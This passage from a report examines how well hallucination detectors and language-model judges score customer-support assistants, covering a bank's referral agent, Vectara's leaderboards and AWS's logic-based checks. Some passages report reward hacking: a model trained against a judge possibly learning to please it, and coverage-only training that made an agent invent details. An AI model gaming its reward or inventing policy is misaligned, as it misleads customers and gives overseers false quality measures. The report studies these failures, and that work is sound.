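Emery and colleagues compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them unsupported, drawn from entailment, question-answering and summarising datasets. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 82%. A detector from Quotient AI, where the researchers work, scored highest, and MiniCheck scored about one point lower.

The ranking changed a great deal with length. On summaries of long government reports, MiniCheck was right only 51% of the time, close to chance, while two detectors that read the whole text at once scored 92% and 94%. The sentence-by-sentence detectors flagged nearly every bad summary and many good ones. The researchers blame the loss of context, since a sentence such as "They must also bring it to the store" means little by itself. False alarms also add up over sentences. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of good sentences will wrongly flag about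 14% of faithful three-sentence replies and 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries.

Support replies are usually short, so checking them by sentence is still reasonable. The comparison on long texts also probably makes the whole-text detectors look better than they are, because the bad summaries were real summaries of other documents, which are much easier to spot than one invented fee.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing detectors on manufactured errors can mislead. The researchers, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, fine-tuned a Mistral model to detect hallucinations. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset whose errors a language model had written on request, but only 0.67 on *RAGTruth*'s question-answering examples, where the errors arose naturally.

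They also built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 examples with natural errors and source texts of up to 94,000 characters. On it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model used as a judge with only a written instruction, had an F1 score of 0.69, and the fine-tuned detector had 0.66. Claude caught 82% of the unsupported answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong, even though about a third of the answers in the dataset were unsupported. With sources over 5,000 characters, Claude's F1 fell to 0.62 and the fine-tuned detector's to 0.50.

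This reverses the order that Zimmerman and colleagues found, probably in part because the judges are better. But the fine-tuned model scored higher on *RAGTruth*, 0.67 to 0.62, and it was not an entailment classifier like RAGHalu. A company with good labelled examples and short sources may still do best with a small classifier. A language-model judge is now the safer starting point for companies that lack such examples or have long documents.

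Labels are a weak point for both methods. A trained TRIVIA+ annotator working alone was right only about 77% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels per sentence and took the majority. When the team deliberately corrupted 15% of the training labels, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell two to three points.

Errors in the test labels distorted the measurement far more. The researchers tested a judge that also saw a few examples, scoring it against labels from another language-model judge instead of people. Its measured F1 was 0.93, but the true figure was 0.69. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. A company that tests its detector against labels from a similar model can therefore get a score that is much too high.

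### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

A company choosing a model for its assistant may look for a published error rate instead of measuring one itself. Vectara, which sells RAG software, has ranked language models since 2023 by how often they add or distort information when summarising a set of articles. It scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), and counts any score below 0.5 as a failure.

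In August 2025, the top models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. Later that year, Vectara replaced its 1,000 mostly short articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, covering law, medicine, finance and other fields. On the new set, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. The latest update found is from May 2026, according to DEV.co, and a CodingFleet snapshot from that month lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

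A company can't take these figures as its own assistant's error rate. The rate jumped when the articles changed, so it depends strongly on the documents, and Vectara found higher rates for longer and more technical ones. A summary of a long article may also contain dozens of statements, any of which can make it fail, while an answer about refunds may contain two. That would make the leaderboard's rates too high for a support assistant. But every model on the leaderboard receives the right article, whereas a support assistant may have to work from the wrong passages or an incomplete customer record.

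The detector's own errors also affect the rates, because every false alarm counts as a failure. Suppose that 2% of a model's summaries are really unsupported and the detector catches 80% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The leaderboard would show 11.4%, and 9.8 percentage points of that would be false alarms. HHEM's error rates on the new articles aren't public, so nobody outside Vectara can correct for them.

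Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested an open version of HHEM. Its balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries was 64% to 77% on three collections of human-labelled summaries, and only 53% on a fourth, FaithBench. FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because existing detectors disagreed about them. HHEM was one of those detectors, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the best general language model in the comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached only 69% on FaithBench.

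To improve on this, the team developed FaithJudge, a language-model judge. For each FaithBench summary it checks, FaithJudge also receives the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). Most of the benefit of adding examples came from catching more errors. FaithJudge's ranking of the models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking, with six of 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

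Vectara now publishes a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge, but it kept HHEM for the main one when it changed the articles. FaithJudge's rates also don't transfer to a support assistant, because they describe how models do on documents already known to cause trouble. The test uses the difficult FaithBench articles and *RAGTruth* sources, and the team removed every source on which no model had made a labelled error. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B.

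The method may be more useful to a company than the ranking. FaithJudge needs human labels for several answers about each document, which is too much work for thousands of news articles but feasible for a handful of policy pages. The invented shop could have staff mark the errors in ten past refund replies, including one that didn't mention the receipt, and give the judge those marked replies with every new reply about refunds. These studies did not test this on company policy, and even with nine labelled summaries of the same article, FaithJudge missed 19% of the unwanted errors.

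## A language-model judge checked against staff: a bank's support agent

A company can set up a language-model judge with only written instructions, but it still has to check how often the verdicts are right. Stoianov and colleagues checked a judge used to assess the support agent in a bank's referral programme. They compared its verdicts with staff labels on 1,025 answers, tried three other models as the judge, and had people review the agent's live conversations.

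### The agent and its sources

The programme pays bonuses when a customer refers a friend who completes certain steps. The agent works from a knowledge base of 12 files: ten documents with the rules for particular products, a list of frequently asked questions, and a reference document on terms and common situations. The files total about 47,000 tokens, few enough to fit in a current model's context window. A separate map lists what each file covers and which source takes precedence.

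The agent has seven read-only tools. Five look up the customer's records, such as the status of an application, the reason for a refusal, or the terms of an offer. Of the other two, one searches the knowledge base for a word or phrase and the other opens a file. The agent then answers the customer, asks a question, hands the conversation to a person, or sends the customer back to general support if the subject has changed. Before answering, it writes a draft and checks it against the evidence and the bank's rules for replies.

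Checking staff replies helped to build the knowledge base. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 searched the files and records for support for each staff statement, and editors and developers used the gaps it found to improve the files and records. The share of statements with full support rose from 60.0% in a pilot to 75.9% after the revisions. For factual claims alone, the final figure was 74.8%. On 100 test examples, the program found 90% of the real gaps, but about a third of the gaps it reported were not real. If those error rates hold for all the staff replies, about 18% of staff claims lacked support, rather than the 25% the program reported.

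### What the judge checks

The researchers built the candidate agents from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model the bank could run in-house. They trained one, here called the imitation model, to copy how GPT-5.5 handled support conversations. They trained the one that went live by reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

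The offline test used 500 conversations chosen at random from those the bank's older bot had passed to a person. Each candidate received each conversation up to the customer's last message and produced one outcome. GPT-5.5 then judged every text answer.

| Agent | Conversations answered in text | Text answers flagged | Flagged answers as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with instructions only | 72.3% | 68.6% | 49.6% |
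| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation model | 60.2% | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Deployed model | 88.9% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

In the last column, which is calculated from the other two, the two trained models are much closer. The imitation model produced nearly as few flagged answers per conversation as the deployed model because it answered less often. For a customer who gets an answer, the relevant figure is the per-answer rate, on which the deployed model is clearly better.

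The researchers chose the deployed model partly by its results on these 500 conversations, which could have inflated its score. They therefore tested both trained models on another 500 conversations from two weeks later. The judge flagged 7.1% of the deployed model's answers and 11.2% of the imitation model's.

The judge receives the conversation, the business rules, descriptions of the tools, the results the agent got from them, and the agent's final answer. The conversation shows what the customer wants but doesn't count as evidence, so the agent can't rely on a customer's claim that a friend was promised a double bonus. A rule in a file the agent never opened doesn't count either, unless it is also in the standing business rules.

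The judge flags an answer for any of four faults, and one answer can have several.

| Fault | Illustration | Imitation model | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | "Your bonus will arrive within eight days", with no source for the deadline | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distortion | The source gives 96 hours for a status update, and the agent promises the bonus within 96 hours | 10.2% | 8.0% |
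| Contradiction | The record shows a refusal, and the agent reports an approval | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Broken response rule | The agent tells an invited friend how much the inviter will earn | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Any fault | | 13.6% | 8.6% |

Stoianov and colleagues call the bottom row the hallucination rate, but it covers more than unsupported claims. It includes disclosures the bank forbids, such as telling an invited friend the inviter's bonus, even if the agent states it correctly. The judge also flags answers that omit information the rules require. This check can catch a dropped condition, such as a refund rule stated without its receipt requirement, as long as someone has written down that the agent must mention it.

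### One set of answers, four judges

The researchers then gave the same answers and instructions to three other judges: GPT-5.2 and two models from Chinese companies, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Text answers flagged by | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Imitation model | 13.6% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

All four judges rank the deployed model ahead of the imitation model, and the difference is statistically significant under each. But the rate of faulty answers varies by a factor of six depending on the judge. For the same set of answers, a company could report that 1.5% were faulty if it used Kimi K3, or 9.5% if it used GPT-5.2. The deployed model has a little over a third fewer faulty answers than the imitation model by the OpenAI judges' count, and two thirds fewer by the other two judges' count.

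The agreement on ranking matters because GPT-5.5 had also scored answers while the deployed model was in training. The model might have learned to write answers that GPT-5.5 scores highly without becoming more faithful to policy. If so, its lead should shrink under judges from other companies. With those judges, the lead fell from 5.0 percentage points to 3.0 and 3.5 but grew in relative terms, so there is little sign of that problem.

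The comparison doesn't show which rate is most accurate, because the researchers tuned the instructions for GPT-5.5 and compared only that judge with staff labels. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have missed real faults or let trivial ones through.

Such gaps probably arise because judges apply different standards to borderline cases. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators on claims from AI search tools. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. It accepted 14 claims that the same annotator had flagged and flagged 6 that the annotator had accepted. The annotators also differed, as GPT-5.2 agreed with one on 82.4% of claims and with the other on 94.1%, although each had labelled a different sample.

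*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which five LLM judges scored two small models that coach dental hygiene students. One judge flagged hallucinations that none of the other four confirmed. No expert had graded the answers, so nobody could tell whether that judge was too strict or the others had missed something.

The bank's results suggest that judges are more reliable for choosing between two versions of an assistant than for estimating its error rate. If a company replaces its judge with a newer model, the measured error rate may jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. The company would need to run both judges on the same old answers before comparing the rates.

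### 1,025 answers labelled by staff

Stoianov and colleagues checked GPT-5.5's verdicts against labels from the bank's support-quality team. Three people reviewed each answer, and up to two more reviewed it if the first three disagreed. An answer counted as faulty if at least one reviewer found an error. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions using 660 earlier answers, then tested the final instructions on 1,025 new answers.

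They report a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.74 and 291 disagreements with staff. These three figures are enough to reconstruct the table of results approximately.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff found an error | 523 | 184 | 707 |
| Staff found no error | 107 | 211 | 318 |
| Total | 630 | 395 | 1,025 |

The judge's detection rate is 74% and its false-alarm rate is 34%. Its precision of 83% is less impressive than it looks, because staff had found an error in 69% of the answers. Flagging every answer would therefore have given a precision of 69% and an F1 score of 0.82, higher than the judge's 0.78.

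Cohen's kappa is a measure that gives no credit to such a detector. It compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The judge and the staff agreed on 734 answers, or 71.6%. The judge flagged 61.5% of answers and the staff flagged 69.0%, so by chance both would flag 42.4% and both would pass 12.0%, for an expected agreement of 54.4%. The observed agreement was 17.2 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 45.6, which gives a kappa of about 0.38. The published figure is 0.378.

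*AdversaBench* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 moderate agreement, while *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a policy assistant for university students, calls 0.400 moderate. Kappa is also much lower than the agreement percentages that companies tend to quote. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers, and found that 85% agreement with people on one common benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

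Kappa also has a weakness, because it falls when one label is rare. The example detector from the beginning has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a base rate of 5%, its kappa is 0.39, almost the same as the bank's judge, although it labels 89.5% of answers correctly. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, its kappa would be 0.70. Kappas from different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare, and the detection and false-alarm rates are more useful to a deployer.

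Comparing average scores is even less informative, because similar averages can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A GPT-5.4 judge gave the student assistant's answers an average groundedness score of 1.667 out of 2, and human raters gave them 1.632, but the two often disagreed about individual answers (kappa 0.400). On correctness, kappa was only 0.144.

### What the disagreements were about

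Stoianov and colleagues went through all 291 disagreements by hand.

| Finding | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge correctly flagged missing information that staff had overlooked | 40 |
| Staff flagged currency symbols that the labelling software had garbled | 70 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that staff considered harmless | 67 |
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| Other | 11 |

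The garbled symbols were not in the agent's original answers, so those 70 answers should count as correct. The 40 answers with missing information should count as faulty. Changing these 110 labels gives a second table.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, after the audit | 563 | 114 | 677 |
| No error, after the audit | 67 | 281 | 348 |
| Total | 630 | 395 | 1,025 |

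The detection rate rises to 83% and the false-alarm rate falls to 19%. Kappa rises to 0.619, which matches the figure in the paper.

All of the remaining false alarms are additions that staff considered harmless. Staff assessed whether the customer had received good advice and could consult live back-office data and full customer records, whereas the judge checked only whether the agent's own evidence supported the answer. The judge could therefore flag an addition that was true according to a record the agent had never seen, or one too minor to mislead anyone. Similarly, the shop assistant's promise of a refund within five working days could be true without any basis in the policy.

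The judge was right about these 67 answers by the strict definition of faithfulness. Counting them as detections would bring the false-alarm rate close to zero and the detection rate to about 85%. But a company that blocked every flagged answer would still withhold 67 replies that its staff would have approved. Withholding a reply is sensible if the agent guessed, because its next guess may be wrong. If the statement is true and useful, the company would do better to add it to the knowledge base.

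The corrected rates may be optimistic because the researchers did the audit themselves and didn't re-examine the 211 answers that both the judge and the staff had passed. Any error in those answers would lower the detection rate.

Some of the agreement was also accidental. The researchers looked at 124 answers that both the judge and staff had flagged and in which the judge had reported only broken response rules. In 69 of them, the judge had found a real violation, but staff had flagged a garbled currency symbol. Without the software fault, staff would presumably have passed these 69 answers as well as the 70 in the audit. Kappa would then have been about 0.42, so fixing the labelling software would have raised it only slightly. Most of the increase to 0.619 comes from counting the judge as correct where staff had overlooked a violation.

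Still, the researchers' rulings on those answers are plausible, because a busy reviewer can easily overlook a missing piece of required information, and checking for it against a written rule is simple. The human labels also had obvious defects. Staff flagged 139 of the 1,025 answers because of garbled symbols. In the data used to adjust the judge, 26% to 30% of the answers counted as faulty had drawn an objection from only one reviewer. When the researchers required three reviewers to agree on an error, kappa rose from 0.378 to 0.434 without any corrections.

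The judge's 103 confirmed misses are more worrying than its false alarms, because the researchers had tuned it to catch as many errors as possible, even if that meant extra flags. It still passed about one faulty answer in six. A smaller share of its flags would also be correct in a deployment where faulty answers are much rarer than in this test.

### What reviewers found in live conversations

In a nine-day trial with live customers, the bank's quality assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each trained model. They didn't know which model had written an answer or how the judge had rated it. Among other things, they checked whether the passages and records available to the agent supported the amounts, deadlines and conditions it stated. They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitation model's answers and 0.6% of the deployed model's.

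The bank then compared the deployed model with the older bot in a larger test. It reports several error rates for the deployed model, which measure quite different things.

| Measurement | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on the 500 offline conversations | Unsupported or distorted claims and broken response rules | 8.6% of text answers |
| Assessors, nine-day trial | Facts without support in the agent's evidence | 0.6% of answers |
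| Assessors, larger test | Critical errors only | 0.7% of 722 segments |
| Assessors, larger test | Any consultation error | 9.3% of interactions |
| Assessors, after launch | Any consultation error | 12.1% of 13,615 consultations |

The critical-error rate corresponds to about five segments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.6%, well under the bank's limit of 5%. The broader rate of 9.3% includes many errors unrelated to invented rules, so its similarity to the judge's 8.6% is a coincidence. The most common error was advice that didn't fit the customer's need, in 6.6% of interactions. The older bot, which chose among prewritten replies, made errors in 25.9% of interactions, mostly by taking an action the customer didn't need.

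The gap between 8.6% and 0.6% has several causes. The offline conversations were harder, because the older bot had failed to finish any of them. The judge also counted broken response rules. Finally, the assessors recorded an error only if at least three of five people chose the same category, whereas one reviewer's objection was enough in the judge's test.

The judge flagged outside knowledge and distortions separately. It found outside knowledge, meaning facts with no source, in 0.8% of the deployed model's answers and 6.0% of the imitation model's, close to the assessors' 0.6% and 5.0%. Nearly all the remaining difference between the judge and the assessors comes from distortions, which the judge found in 8.0% of the deployed model's answers.

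In principle the assessors should have caught distortions too, such as a promise to pay within 96 hours when the source gives 96 hours for a status update. Perhaps the harder conversations produced more distortions, or the judge objected to loose wording that people would accept. The low rates from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fit the second explanation. But distortions are also easy to overlook, because a reviewer who finds the answer's figure in the source may stop checking. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes, so 0.6% is best read as the rate of plainly unsupported facts, and it probably underestimates the rate of all unsupported claims.

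A judge's false-alarm rate can also change from one set of answers to another. GPT-5.5 flagged 19% of the answers that the corrected staff labels marked as acceptable. In the offline test it flagged only 8.6% of all the deployed model's answers, so it can't have flagged more than about 9% of the acceptable ones. The staff-labelled answers may have contained more borderline additions. To know its judge's false-alarm rate, a company has to measure it on answers from the assistant it is running.

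### Better search barely helped

Stoianov and colleagues tested whether the agent's errors came from failing to find the right rule. In 207 conversations that required the knowledge base, they replaced the deployed model's search results with the passages known to be relevant. The share of flagged answers barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the whole knowledge base at once had a similarly small effect, from 17.5% to 17.1%.

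So the agent usually had the right passage and misused it, which fits the large number of distortions. The bank's knowledge base has only 12 files, and its editors had already revised it to fill the gaps that staff replies exposed. The result may not hold for organisations with thousands of overlapping documents, where the right passage is harder to find.

Letting the model reason for longer before answering helped much more. With reasoning switched off, the judge flagged 15.3% of the deployed model's answers. The rate fell to 12.7% with a 1,000-token reasoning limit, 10.3% with 3,000 and 8.6% with 5,000. Removing the limit lowered it only to 8.4%, so the bank kept the 5,000-token limit. Changing only the instructions reduced the rate by a much smaller proportion. An automatic search through 50 versions lowered the untrained Qwen model's rate from 68.6% to 58.6%.

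### Rewarding support, coverage or both

Training the agent to copy staff replies would teach it to state facts it can't look up. The researchers tried removing the unsupported claims before training. This can make a reply faithful but leave the customer's question unanswered. The resulting agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of the offline conversations, compared with 80.4% for the imitation model.

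For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the staff replies as a checklist instead. The model wrote eight attempts at each conversation, and a judge scored every attempt on support and coverage. *Support*, as we use it here, is the share of the attempt's claims that the retrieved evidence supported. (Stoianov and colleagues call this precision, which is different from flag precision.) *Coverage* is the share of the staff member's claims that the attempt included. The researchers trained separate models with different combinations of the two scores.

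| What the training rewarded | Text answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of all staff claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage of staff claims with support | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of support and coverage of supported claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

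When coverage was the only goal, the model could add invented details to the facts on the checklist without penalty. The resulting agent best addressed what customers wanted, but about four in five of its answers were flagged. A company that measured only helpfulness would have chosen it. When support was the only goal, the model became evasive, giving short replies, leaving parts of the question unanswered or passing the customer to a person.

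Combining the two scores as an F1 has a less obvious flaw. Suppose an attempt covers only 20% of the checklist. Removing its unsupported claims, so that support rises from 50% to 100%, raises F1 only from 0.29 to 0.33. The model has little reason to stop inventing. The final reward starts instead from this expression, where *p* is support and *c* is coverage, adjusted for whether the reply meets the customer's need:

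*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*)

At 20% coverage, the same correction raises the score from 0.22 to 0.44. Switching to this formula, with the rest of the reward unchanged, lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%.

Two additions also had a large effect. Early versions of the model almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memory, so the researchers added a small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections. This cut the rate from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling the bonus made the results worse, possibly because the model could then reach the maximum score with a less faithful answer. A penalty for breaking response rules cut the rate further, to 17.2%. Part of that drop was to be expected, because the offline judge counts broken rules as errors.

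The researchers acknowledge that their findings cover one programme, in one language, at one organisation, and an agent that can look things up but not change anything. The offline test stops after a single reply, so it can't show how errors develop over a conversation. They chose reward designs and model versions using the same 500 conversations, so the results there may look better than they should. The larger live test ran for eight days, followed by about five weeks of monitoring, which is too short to show how the agent performs when the programme's rules change. Checking against the knowledge base can't detect errors in the knowledge base itself.

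### Judges at Nubank and ByteDance

Other companies have compared their judges with staff but have published less about the errors. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the agent collected a full delivery address before sending a new card. Three operations analysts labelled the conversations, and their majority vote set the final label.

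The team began with brief instructions, then had a program called GEPA rewrite them using the analysts' written explanations. The address judge's instructions grew from about 12 lines to 80. With the short version, the judge had penalised the agent for not asking for an address even when the customer had confirmed the one on file. The longer version raised accuracy on held-out conversations from 68.9% to 88.9%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 77.8%. The judge that checks card-delivery data, probably the closest to a faithfulness check, improved from 58.1% to 73.0%.

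Accuracy of 73% on a fairly even split of labels corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, not far from the 0.378 in the referral programme before corrections. The higher kappas that Gupta and colleagues report, from 0.745 to 0.950, measure agreement between pairs of judge models on a different question, about failures to reissue a card. On that question the judge matched the analysts 82.0% of the time, a kappa of about 0.64. Clearer instructions had made the models agree more closely with each other than with the analysts. Agreement between models is useful if the company later has to replace its judge, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

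(The figures for the original instructions need some caution. The paper gives GPT-4.1-mini 77.8% accuracy on the reissue question, but also says that this model gave every example the same label, which on an almost even split would produce about 50%.)

Across 11 versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent, those in which the judges found fewer failures offline generally got better satisfaction scores from customers. The judge's preferences did not predict live performance for the referral programme's agent. A version that followed the bank's template answers more closely won 74.2% of the comparisons that a judge decided, but it finished only 78.6% of live conversations without human help, against 84.4% for the version the bank deployed. The judge had agreed reasonably well with people about which answer followed the template better, with a kappa of 0.63, but following the template was a poor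 measure of usefulness.

ByteDance instead trained a dedicated judge for its customer-service model, OlaMind. According to *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, an early version of the judge sorted answers into hallucinated and sound. People reviewed the answers it flagged as hallucinated, and its false alarms became difficult training examples of sound answers. General language models reviewed the answers it passed, and the team discarded any on which the models disagreed. This process corrects false alarms well but is much less effective at correcting misses, because if the judge and the general models all overlooked an invented rule, the answer containing it went into the training data as sound.

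The finished judge agreed with staff on 82.6% of 5,000 labelled answers. The paper doesn't give the judge's detection rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of those answers that were hallucinated, so we can't tell from the accuracy figure how many hallucinated answers the judge misses.

The ByteDance judge found hallucinations in 16.5% of GPT-5.2's answers, 19.7% of OlaMind's and 20.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's, on conversations chosen because hallucinations had occurred in them. The judge is wrong about one answer in six, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of which model is more faithful. OlaMind had also been trained against the same kind of verdict later used to score it. Stoianov and colleagues could test for that problem by using judges from other companies, but ByteDance published no such comparison. Its independent evidence is a daily manual check of live conversations, which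 found hallucinations in fewer than 10% of them.

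## Translating policy into logic: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A language-model judge interprets the policy anew for every answer, and another model may interpret it differently. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which settle the interpretation in advance by turning a written policy into logical rules that staff can inspect and correct. Language models then translate each of the assistant's answers into the same logical terms, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, tests the answer against the rules.

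*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the system, ARc, and reports that it exceeds 99% soundness. The paper defines soundness unusually, and in the same test ARc approved only about one in seven correct answers.

### From policy to rules

In the first stage, software splits the policy into short passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules. For the invented shop, the variables might record whether the item was in the sale, whether the customer has the receipt, how many days have passed since the purchase, and whether she can have a refund or an exchange. The model might write three rules:

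- If the item was not in the sale, the customer has the receipt and no more than 30 days have passed, she can have a refund.
- If the item was in the sale, she cannot have a refund.
- If the item was in the sale, she can have an exchange.

These rules don't settle what happens to customers without a receipt. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days "if they have the receipt", and most readers would assume that customers without one get no refund. A solver can't conclude this without a rule for it, so somebody at the shop has to decide whether to add one. The method is useful even before it checks any answers, because it forces the shop to make such decisions explicit.

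The software then combines the passages into one set of rules and looks for contradictions and unused variables. Staff can read the rules as plain "if ... then ..." sentences and write test questions with the verdicts they expect. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also describes a report that links each rule to its source sentences. This review is manageable for a refund page but much harder for a long manual. When An and colleagues ran the software on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

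### From an answer to a verdict

In the second stage, three language models separately translate the customer's question and the assistant's answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. The solver then tests whether the rules and premises make the conclusion true or false, or leave it undecided. By default, it gives a firm verdict only if all three translations support the same logical claim.

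The table applies the verdicts to the shop, with the responses that AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends.

| Verdict | What it means | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows | "You paid full price ten days ago and have the receipt, so you can have a refund" | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules | "It was a sale item, so you can have a refund" | Rewrite it, and block it if that fails |
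| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You paid full price ten days ago, so you can have a refund" | Add the missing condition or ask the customer |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules | "As your full-price jacket was a sale item, you can exchange it" | Ask the customer to clarify, and review the policy |
| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You can return it", which could mean a refund or an exchange | Ask the customer to clarify |
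| Untranslatable | The rules have no variables for the subject | "We deduct a 10% restocking fee" | Send the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

A further verdict covers text that is too complex to process.

This method's clearest advantage over an entailment classifier is the "satisfiable" verdict. The example answer omits the receipt requirement, an error that classifiers tend to accept. The solver also returns a scenario in which the answer would be false, here a customer without a receipt, which the assistant can use to identify what to add.

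Invented rules are a much bigger problem. The restocking fee is a policy fabrication, but the solver can't test it because the shop's rules have no variable for fees. AWS treats such statements as off-topic and suggests sending them. Cursor's one-device rule could have passed in the same way, unless the company had already written a rule about devices.

An answer can also combine a real rule with an invented one. AWS's sample code for combining verdicts ranks "untranslatable" as less serious than "valid". With that code, "You can have a refund, minus a 10% restocking fee" could count as valid overall if the customer meets the refund conditions. AWS warns that a valid verdict covers only the translated parts. *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a "fake doctor's note". The statement may pass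 because the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service can list the claims it failed to translate, so a company could block any answer that contains one.

The company has to do the blocking itself, because ARc only returns verdicts. The company also has to make sure the check runs. With two of the three ways of calling the service, if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, the service skips the check and returns an ordinary response with no error message.

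### A park ticket

An and colleagues illustrate the method with the prices at an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1, and five cost $3. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

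A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash paid towards the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

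She can afford the visit with about six cents left over if she buys credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer valid. Each calculated the $35.75 and dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, without working out the total. The solver returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which she doesn't.

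That verdict would stop the wrong answer, though most people would call it false. The visitor wanted to know whether there was any way to get in, while the logical version treated her use of credits as unknown.

The result also depends on how the tax rule is interpreted, and no solver can determine which interpretation the park intended. The calculation taxes only the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the visit would cost $35.94 with 15 credits, and the chatbot would be right.

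### What "over 99% soundness" measures

The researchers tested ARc on an extended version of ConditionalQA, a public dataset of questions about long documents. Many of the answers are correct only under stated conditions. The extended version has 377 supported answers and 186 unsupported ones. The researchers used unvetted rules to check each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in total.

| | Not approved | Approved | Total |
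|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 548 | 10 | 558 |
| Supported answers | 962 | 169 | 1,131 |
| Total | 1,510 | 179 | 1,689 |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which here is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes the 1,131 decisions about supported answers, which could not have been wrong approvals. Among unsupported answers alone, the miss rate is 1.8%.

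That is still a low miss rate, but ARc achieved it by approving very few answers. It approved 14.9% of the supported answers, so its false-alarm rate was 85.1%, and about 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

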